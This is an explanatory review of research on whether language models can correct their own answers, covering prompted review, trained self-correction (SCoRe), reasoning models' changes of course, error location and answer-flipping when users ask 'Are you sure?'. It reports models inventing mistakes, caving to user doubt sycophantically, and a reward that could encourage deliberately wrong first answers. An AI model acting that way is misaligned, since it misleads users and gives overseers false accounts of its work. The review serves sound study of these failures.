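In this procedure, the model answers a question, reviews its answer after an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and answers again using its review. Huang and colleagues ran the review and re-answering steps up to twice. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts from memory (HotpotQA).

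The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, the researchers compared each of the model's answers with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the two matched.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
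| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

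Some of these drops are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the CommonSenseQA questions, so its two-point loss there amounts to four questions. But GPT-3.5 answered all 1,221, and its accuracy fell by almost half.

A model told to find problems in its answer may invent one to comply, because the instruction implies that there are some. Researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 a more neutral instruction, which said that the answer could be correct or incorrect, but Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K still fell 18.5 points after one review. When Llama-2 was told to verify the answer and explain, its accuracy fell only four points on GSM8K but 40 on CommonSenseQA. None of the wordings the researchers tried raised either model's accuracy.

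Two of GPT-3.5's replies show that a model can misidentify its mistake or report one it didn't make. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 people, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. After reviewing its answer, it gave the correct total, $24, but said its mistake had been to state that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem itself says. In the other problem, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that Terry spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days. When told to find problems with its answer, it said it had miscalculated and switched to a wrong answer.

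Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

### Why earlier studies had reported success

Two well-known methods from 2023 had seemed to show the opposite. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model criticises and rewrites its own output over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, a model writes notes on what went wrong and tries again. Huang and colleagues object to each for a different reason.

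They object to Reflexion's stopping rule, shown in the last column of the table. The rule sets the caving rate *k* to zero by design, so the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, reduces to (1 − *a*)*c*, which cannot be negative.

Even random guessing looks like self-correction under this rule. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so guessing at random among the untried ones would correct half of all wrong answers within two further attempts. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 per cent to 87.9 per cent, not far below the 89.7 per cent it achieved by reviewing its answers.

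This objection applies to only part of the work on Reflexion. Kamoi and colleagues call its HotpotQA experiment unrealistic for the same reason, but they consider its experiments on games and programming fair. In those experiments, the feedback came from the game or from running the code, which someone using the method in practice could also do.

Self-Refine had a different problem, a weak first instruction. One of its tasks was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first instruction did not make clear that the model had to use all of them. The feedback step then had the model identify missing concepts. Self-Refine raised the share of concepts covered from 44 to 67 per cent. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8 per cent on its first attempt, and adding Self-Refine's review lowered this to 75.1 per cent.

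A review also requires extra text, which the model could have used to solve the problem again. Researchers can account for this with a compute-matched baseline, in which the model generates the same amount of text without any review. The usual version takes the majority answer from several independent attempts. Huang and colleagues applied this test to a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. With nine responses per problem, debate raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7 to 83.0 per cent, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 per cent. Most of the gain from debate could therefore have come from having more answers to choose from, rather than from the copies correcting each other.

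### Conditions for success

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research published up to May 2024 to find out when self-correction works. They found no reliable evidence that a model could improve its answers on general tasks using only feedback it had written in response to a prompt. In the studies they reviewed, producing good feedback was the hard part. Many researchers had assumed that self-correction would work because recognising an error seems easier than avoiding it.

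Self-correction worked in three situations. The first is when the model has reliable external feedback, for instance from running a program. The second is when the answer is unusually easy to check. If the answer is a list, for example, the model can turn each item into a separate question, which may be easier than the original one. The third is when developers have trained the model on a large amount of data to correct answers.

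In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues also ask whether the first answer was as good as it could have been. If a model may search the web only while revising, a better second answer might only mean that it should have searched the first time. They call comparing the two answers unfair in that case. They accept feedback from running code, since a program has to exist before anyone can run it.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a newer form of external feedback that arrives while the model is still reasoning. As the model writes, software extracts mathematical claims from the text and checks them. If a claim fails, the software stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty step, and adds a sentence in the model's voice. One example begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the differing values of an equation's two sides. The model no longer has to notice or locate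 the error, but it still has to find the right derivation.

### Later reports of gains

Some researchers reject the negative conclusion. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that many studies have already demonstrated the ability, mostly through carefully written prompts. These studies include Self-Refine and Reflexion, so part of the evidence is open to the objections above. The paper also cites a study in which more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, although that study's conclusions about model reasoning were rather pessimistic.

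Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, report larger gains on a benchmark called CorrectBench. They tested a range of methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over several models. Self-Refine raised accuracy on all six datasets with reported results, by 1.1 to 22.1 points. Reflexion without external tools lowered accuracy on five of six datasets, by as much as 18.8 points, but with tools it raised accuracy on all six.

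Self-Refine's largest gain, from 18.6 to 40.7 per cent, was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA normally offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25 per cent. If the models saw those options, their first answers were worse than guesses, which suggests a poor first prompt or trouble extracting the answers from the models' output. Some of the gain may then have little to do with finding errors in reasoning. Gains of five to eight points on the three sets of mathematics problems are harder to explain this way. But the main results compare each method with a single answer, given either directly or after step-by-step reasoning, so they do not show whether a majority vote using the same amount of computation would have done as well.

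The form of the answer can also affect whether a review helps. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions with and without answer options, and let them revise up to five times. Without options, accuracy rose quickly in the first round or two and then levelled off or fell, as later revisions drifted from the question and introduced new mistakes. With options, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept right answers but seldom corrected wrong ones.

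In contrast, GPT-3.5 had abandoned many correct options on CommonSenseQA. The instructions may explain the difference. Rahmani and colleagues encouraged the models to refine their earlier answers, whereas Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems. The newer experiment compares revision only with a direct answer and with step-by-step reasoning, so it also doesn't show whether several independent attempts would have achieved the same early gains.

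### Training a model to correct itself

The best evidence for intrinsic self-correction comes from changing the model rather than the prompt. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers to competition mathematics problems. After each first answer, right or wrong, they told the model that there "might be an error in the solution above" and asked it to correct any error. Before training, this lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent.

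The obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate examples of successful corrections, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues collected the model's own two-step attempts, kept those in which a wrong answer became right, and trained on them. Training did not improve the model's second attempts, which were right 41.2 per cent of the time. This is not surprising, since changing the answer was the right choice in every example it had seen. When they added examples in which both answers were right, second attempts were only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than first ones.

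Another version paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, which gave a gain of 1.8 points between the attempts. Adding pairs in which both answers were right removed the gain, because the model stopped changing its answers.

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons for these failures. First, the model learns to correct a fixed collection of old mistakes, but training also changes the mistakes it makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the stored answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, a model can do well in training by giving its best first answer and then repeating it with minor edits. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of training the model to imitate examples, also had this second problem.

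Their method, SCoRe, is a form of reinforcement learning with two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer and a penalty if its first answers move away from those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed just by improving its first answer. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer, leaving aside a small penalty for drifting from the original model, is

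*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −α |

The bonus rewards a model for correcting a wrong answer and penalises it for spoiling a right one. In principle, it could also encourage the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. Counting the reward for the first answer as well, two right answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, which is more if α is above 1. This doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where SCoRe raised the accuracy of first answers to 60.0 per cent with or without the bonus.

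After training, the model's accuracy rose from 60.0 per cent on first answers to 64.4 per cent on second answers, a gain of 4.4 points. The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between first and second answers, and the paper's reported improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between these two changes. On the 500 test problems, the trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and changed seven right answers to wrong ones.

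Most of the improvement came from keeping right answers. The correction rate (the share of wrong answers the model fixed) rose from about 10 to 14.5 per cent, while the caving rate (the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones) fell from 30 per cent to just over 2 per cent. At the original rates, asking for a second answer would raise accuracy only for a model that gets less than about 24 per cent of problems right at first. At the new rates, that threshold is about 86 per cent.

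With the same amount of computation, revising answers helped the SCoRe-trained model more than generating additional ones. Majority voting over 32 answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, having the model revise each one once, and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. In programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, accuracy rose from 52.4 per cent on the first attempt to 64.6 per cent on the second.

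The known answers guided the training, but the model did not have them during the test, so its revisions still count as intrinsic self-correction. Kumar and colleagues trained the model to revise only once, and further rounds may help less. Newer training methods, including the one in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), are still compared with SCoRe.

### Changes of course in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning has taught them to do this well. The reasoning sometimes contains a phrase like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", followed by a new approach. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, presented one such passage as an "aha moment". If the models really do reconsider their reasoning in these passages, they are already correcting themselves before anyone questions them.

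d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments in more than a million reasoning texts. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and saved copies of the models throughout training. GPT-4o then judged whether each text contained a real change of strategy, since a "wait" on its own may be only a figure of speech. About 6 per cent of the texts did, and the changes did not become more useful as training went on.

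In mathematics, the smallest model was right 14 per cent of the time when it changed course and 33 per cent when it did not. The larger Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The combined figures for all three tasks, 2.6 and 16.4 per cent, make the relative gap look misleadingly wide because the smallest model changed course most often on the sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved either way.

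A model may change course mostly when its first approach is already failing, so the change itself may not cause the wrong answer. Comparing attempts at the same problem partly accounted for this and reduced the gap in mathematics to about eight points. But even on the same problem, the model may change course mainly in the attempts that are going badly. The results therefore show that a phrase such as "wait, let's re-evaluate" is poor evidence that a correct answer will follow, but they don't establish that changing course does harm.

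The researchers also queried the smallest model again after each attempt, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider" and a request to think step by step. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, as 50,574 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. They take this as a sign that the effect is more than random switching.

The model had given about 217,000 wrong answers and 103,000 right ones, so the correction rate and the caving rate were both about 23 per cent. It was as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, and its accuracy improved because most of its initial answers were wrong. The main results also include no compute-matched baseline to account for the model's second chance to reason at length.

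Stronger reasoning models have not gained much from reviewing their answers either. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on five tasks, including competition mathematics and finding a checkmate in one move. One round of Self-Refine lowered average accuracy from 73 to 70 per cent for o3-mini and from 69 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reflexion lowered it to 72 and 55 per cent.

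Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model describe the task instead of criticising its answer. The model lists the given values, the constraints and the general type of problem, then uses this description to write a new answer. Average accuracy rose to 78 per cent for o3-mini and 72 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. However, the model can improve its answer this way without having found a fault in the first one. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, a fair comparison would also let the model write the description before its first attempt.

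*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of newer models, gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. Over five turns without feedback, the pass rate rose from 29.5 to 31.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 27.5 to 29.1 per cent for GPT-5 and from 18.7 to 20.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Revising no longer made these models' answers much worse, but it improved them very little.

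DeepSeek-R1's reasoning suggests why later turns add so little. In its first answer, the model often checked its work and tried alternatives. From the second turn on, it wrote about 70 per cent less reasoning, and in one example it mainly confirmed that the existing solution was consistent. A reasoning model may catch all the errors it can before it gives its first answer. In a related explanation, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer shallow errors and that their remaining errors are deeper and harder to correct.

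GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released in August 2025, and newer models may do better. The strict pass mark also does not count partial improvements, so an answer that goes from satisfying five checklist items to nine still fails.

### Using feedback once it arrives

The same models improved greatly when Lee and colleagues told them which items on the checklist they had missed. By the fifth turn, Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 98.4 per cent of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 94.7 per cent and GPT-5 on 79.0 per cent. When the researchers gave Gemini the whole checklist without saying which items it had missed, it still reached 75.8 per cent. When they revealed only half of the items, models fixed those but struggled with the rest.

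Most of these models could evidently revise an answer once told what it lacked. But the checklists may have revealed part of the solution, since other models had written most of them with access to the reference answer. An item that states the missing point leaves the model with little to work out.

*Feedback Friction*, a 2025 paper by Dongwei Jiang and others, found that models can persist with wrong answers even after targeted external feedback from a source that has the right answer. The feedback may be partly at fault, because criticism in ordinary language can be vague or incomplete.

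*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by using requirements that a simple program can check. In one task, a model had to write a text with an exact word count and include certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported the current length, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. Other tasks required placing words in particular positions, or writing a set number of sentences while avoiding forbidden words or keeping to limits on sentence length. The models could revise up to eight times.

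The best recent models almost always met all the requirements. Averaged over the three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 per cent. At the low end, Qwen3 1.7B succeeded in 17.4 per cent. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8 per cent, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, reached only 56.0 per cent.

The weaker models started from worse drafts, but they were also worse at revising. When Llama 3.1 8B and other small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'. The size of the requested change hardly affected some models' revisions. For requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20, one Qwen3 model's typical revision left the word count unchanged.

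In 85 per cent of the failed attempts to write a text of an exact length, the model resubmitted an earlier draft in full, although it had received feedback from the program on what was wrong with that draft. Jiang and colleagues then deleted the earlier conversation, leaving only the task, the latest draft and the feedback on it. This increased the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B escaped the repetition on its next revision by 42 percentage points, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22 per cent.

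## Does self-correction fail at noticing, locating or repairing the error?

A model that reviews a wrong answer and leaves it wrong may have missed the mistake, blamed the wrong step, or found the mistake and failed to fix it. Huang and colleagues could not tell these failures apart, because they mainly compared answers before and after the review. Other researchers have tested noticing, locating and repairing errors separately, often by doing one of these tasks for the model and checking whether it could do the rest.

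### Finding and repairing a wrong step

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) built BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2. The solutions cover five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking shuffled objects, deducing an order from clues, arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets. For all but the bracket puzzles, at least three people without special training looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

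PaLM 2 was given the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" to sort. The fourth step of its solution left out "hypochlorite", but the final answer had all four words in the right order, so checking the answer would not have revealed the mistake.

The researchers asked five models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering 53 per cent correctly when it judged the steps one at a time. PaLM 2 got at most 25 per cent right, on solutions it had written itself, and GPT-3.5 at most 15 per cent. Judging each step separately also led models to report more mistakes in correct solutions, probably because each extra judgement was another chance to report a mistake wrongly. A teacher who questions every line of a model's solution could also lead it to report mistakes that aren't there.

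To test repair, Tyen and colleagues supplied the error's location. They deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, had PaLM 2 write a different step (with up to eight tries), and let it finish the solution from there. For comparison, they restarted solutions from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
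|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location of the error helped a lot, but "can correct them" overstates the result, because most wrong answers stayed wrong in every kind of puzzle. The test is also narrower than repair in a conversation, because PaLM 2 never saw the faulty step and only had to write a better continuation from correct earlier steps. When a person asks about a line in a model's answer, the faulty text stays in the conversation and can keep misleading the model. Jiang and colleagues found that deleting old drafts helped a model stop resubmitting them.

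Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, use a similar restart to train models. After a failed attempt, the model identifies its first wrong step, goes back to just before it, and tries several new continuations. These succeeded nearly twice as often when the part the model kept contained no errors. The models located their errors well enough for the training to work, but they didn't have to notice that anything was wrong, because a check against the known answer had already identified the failed attempts.

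### Newer models and harder errors

Finding the wrong step in these puzzles is now much less of an obstacle. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave BIG-Bench Mistake to several reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 scored between 83 and 92 per cent on four of the puzzles and 64 per cent on word sorting. GPT-4's scores ranged from 17 to 62 per cent when it judged whole solutions at once.

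The researchers also inserted faulty steps into the reasoning of nine open models, using only problems that all nine had already solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". Accuracy fell when another model paraphrased the reasoning, which kept the content but removed many of these phrases. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found no such benefit when models changed their line of reasoning, but their models were often working on problems they could not solve.

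Mistakes in difficult problems are harder to locate, even for experts. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to advanced physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent of the time on exactly which step was wrong. One possible reason, described in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), is that a solution may visibly break down some distance after the step that caused the problem.

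Eight models then checked the physics solutions. Without the correct answer, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed) was 64 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. In another test, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the models sound solutions along with a wrong answer presented as the known correct one. The share of sound solutions that the models flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed a correct step in the reasoning.

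A model can therefore point to a precise step without having found a mistake. In guided questioning, a questioner who has made clear that the answer is wrong may take the model's choice of step as a sign that it understands why.

Models can also correct an answer without noticing that it was wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured noticing and correcting separately on school mathematics. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 per cent of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27 per cent of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 per cent and corrected 29 per cent, probably because a model told to check its work often solves the problem again instead. GPT-3.5's high recognition rate may mean little, because the test included only wrong solutions and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100 per cent.

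When these two models received error locations they had proposed themselves, their correction rates fell to 15 and 13 per cent. A third model, from DeepSeek, did better with such locations, but it had made only 30 errors. Nobody checked whether the proposed locations were right, so the drop may be due to wrong locations rather than to giving locations in general.

### The same error in two places

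A model can fail to correct an error even when it has the knowledge to recognise it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, the question might be what 1 + 1 is, followed by "The answer is 3." If that sentence was in the user's message, a model would explain that the answer is 2, but if it was in the model's own reply, the model might end its turn without correcting it.

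Tsui tested 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics, inserted errors | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics, errors made by a model | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

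Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average was 64.5 per cent, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix many of the errors they left uncorrected.

But the two conditions differ in more than who seems to have made the error. A user's message calls for a response, while a model can stop after writing its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the text's position in the conversation.

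"Wait" makes it harder for a model to stop, and it also hints that something is wrong. Half of Tsui's trivial questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two numbers is smaller, so for these the hint was enough to identify the right answer. Tsui also added the word only after errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment, which did include right answers, a longer prompt beginning with "Wait" made a small model abandon right answers as often as it corrected wrong ones.

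Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for chat models seldom include a mistake and then correct it. In five common collections, the median example contained no words like "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

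To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. A small part of this reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors on two of the three sets of problems. Most of it came from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own reply. On school mathematics, the share it corrected rose from 2 to 36 per cent.

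*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificially inserted errors was not enough to teach models to correct themselves. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that models can learn to correct a stored set of mistakes without getting better at correcting new mistakes of their own.

Tsui also found a trace of the blind spot in the internal activations of two small models, which are the numbers they compute while processing text. The activations differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. When Tsui subtracted the average difference while Llama-3.1-8B was processing an error in its own reply, the share of right answers on school mathematics rose from 2 to as much as 31 per cent. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations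 in the same direction as the subtraction, so it seems to work in some other way.

These results concern errors that Tsui inserted into the conversation. When three small models were shown errors they had made themselves, presented as a user's, they corrected only 4 to 11 per cent of them. The blind spot therefore accounts for a small part of the errors these models fail to correct. The rest may be errors they cannot recognise, whether presented as their own or as a user's.

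### Moving a claim out of the model's reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a claim seems to come from someone else. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning, let the model continue for two turns, and kept only the problems in which the model failed to correct the claim.

Next, they added an exact copy of the claim outside the model's reasoning. The copy appeared as a user message, with or without "Wait" in front, as calculator output, or as an entry in the system's memory. The comparison condition had no copy. Every version ended with the same instruction to audit the reasoning so far and to identify and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models tested, then judged whether each reply, including its own, explicitly rejected the claim.

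The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. The table gives the percentage of replies that explicitly rejected the claim, leaving out the calculator and "Wait" versions.

| Model and task | No copy | Copy from the user | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 17 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0 | 60 | 87 |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 77 | 93 | 93 |
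| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 80 | 63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 93 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 67 | 73 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40 | 90 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 67 | 73 | 90 |
| Gemma-3-12B, mathematics | 30 | 97 | 97 |
| Phi-4-14B, mathematics | 20 | 93 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 53 | 50 | 83 |

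In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one kind of copy produced a significant increase, and the largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two combinations started at 67 and 77 per cent, which left less room for improvement. With a stricter test that corrects for the number of comparisons, nine combinations still showed an effect.

In tests of Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised explicit correction by only seven points, so repetition alone does not explain the result. A general warning in the instruction that "previous thoughts may contain errors" didn't help either. With that warning, the model rejected the claim in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent with the usual instruction.

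Setting the claim apart with brackets or a neutral tag, without attributing it to anyone, raised the figure to between 33 and 40 per cent. Presenting it as a user's message raised the figure to 43 per cent, hardly more. Presenting it as a memory entry raised the figure to 70 per cent, but this fell to 30 per cent when the researchers replaced the "memory" label with a nonsense word. In this model, much of the effect therefore seems to depend on setting the claim apart and on the meaning of the label, rather than on the outside role itself.

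Chen and colleagues conclude that models can often check a claim in their own reasoning but don't treat it as something separate that they can name and reject. Their figures for final answers support the first point. Without any copy, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 17 per cent of cases but gave the right final answer in 77 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim in mathematics, yet its final answer was right 70 per cent of the time. The models had apparently recalculated without mentioning the error.

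For the same reason, the copies mostly exposed errors rather than improving accuracy. With the memory entry, 80 per cent of Qwen2.5-72B's final answers were right, as were 57 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's, down from 70 per cent. None of the changes in final accuracy was significant, but 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

### Quoting a claim back to the model

A question that quotes a claim, such as "You wrote that 5 × 16 = 96. Is that right?", also separates the claim from the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this could help even if the questioner expresses no doubt. In ten of the 12 combinations, adding "Wait" to the user's message did not improve the results. A teacher could use such a question to get the model to discuss a step it would otherwise silently recalculate.

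However, the quotation was not completely neutral, because the instruction was to look for wrong results and the only result singled out was wrong. A model could therefore have done well by rejecting any claim it was given.

The researchers would have needed to restate correct claims as well to rule this out, and they did not. They acknowledge this and call measuring the rate of false corrections the natural next experiment. Tsui's main comparison has the same gap. The two experiments therefore show that moving a wrong claim makes models more likely to correct it, but not that it makes them better at telling wrong claims from right ones.

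Better evidence on this point comes from computer code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate fixes for real software problems. Some fixes passed the software's tests and others failed. When each fix appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix received a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when a model rated a fix it had just written in the same conversation, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply.

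The models overrated their own work, mainly when it was faulty. Presenting the code as someone else's lowered their ratings of faulty fixes more than their ratings of working ones, so it did not just make them more suspicious. However, the models were rating code, not answering questions about a particular step. Saying in the instructions that the model had written the code also made little difference, so telling a model to imagine that a stranger wrote its answer may not help.

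According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models object less often to false statements attributed to a textbook than to ones attributed to a friend. They also object less often when the user asks for information than when the user asks them to verify the statement. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models given a wrong claim from an outside source adopted it at most 3 per cent of the time. When told to treat the claim as true and not verify it, Qwen2.5-72B adopted it in 70 per cent of cases. Models may therefore agree with a claim instead of checking it if the questioner presents it as an established fact.

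A fair test of quoting a model's steps back to it would quote sound and faulty steps equally often, with the same wording, and count how many of each the model withdraws. If questioners quote only faulty steps, the quotation itself shows the model where the error is. Gregorcic and colleagues' conversation about momentum includes only one quotation of a valid step, which ChatGPT-3.5 withdrew.

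## When a user only asks "Are you sure?", does the model reconsider or give in?

"Are you sure?" doesn't identify a step to check, as quoting one would, and a user who asks it after every answer doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. If the model then changes a right answer to a wrong one, it may have given in to the doubt implied by the question, or it may just have made a mistake on its second attempt.

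### Counting abandoned answers

Researchers first studied such challenges as a trigger for sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants. According to *Certainty robustness*, all five were consistently sycophantic, for example wrongly admitting mistakes when a user pushed back. Sharma and colleagues traced this partly to training, in which developers reward chatbots for replies that people rate highly, often using a second model to predict the ratings. Both the people and these models sometimes scored an agreeable wrong answer above a correct one.

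In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test, the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered classification questions from seven datasets and then received one of five challenges. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 per cent.

The wording of the challenge made a large difference. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", models changed 27 per cent of their answers and their accuracy fell by 8 points. When the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?", models changed 57 per cent and their accuracy fell by 23 points, about as much as when the user claimed that a teacher had called the answer wrong. With the second wording, the user disagrees with the answer but still doesn't identify an error.

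A model that never changes its answers gets a perfect score if we count only the right answers it abandons, even though it never corrects a mistake. Laban and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also reporting overall accuracy and how often models changed wrong answers. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones.

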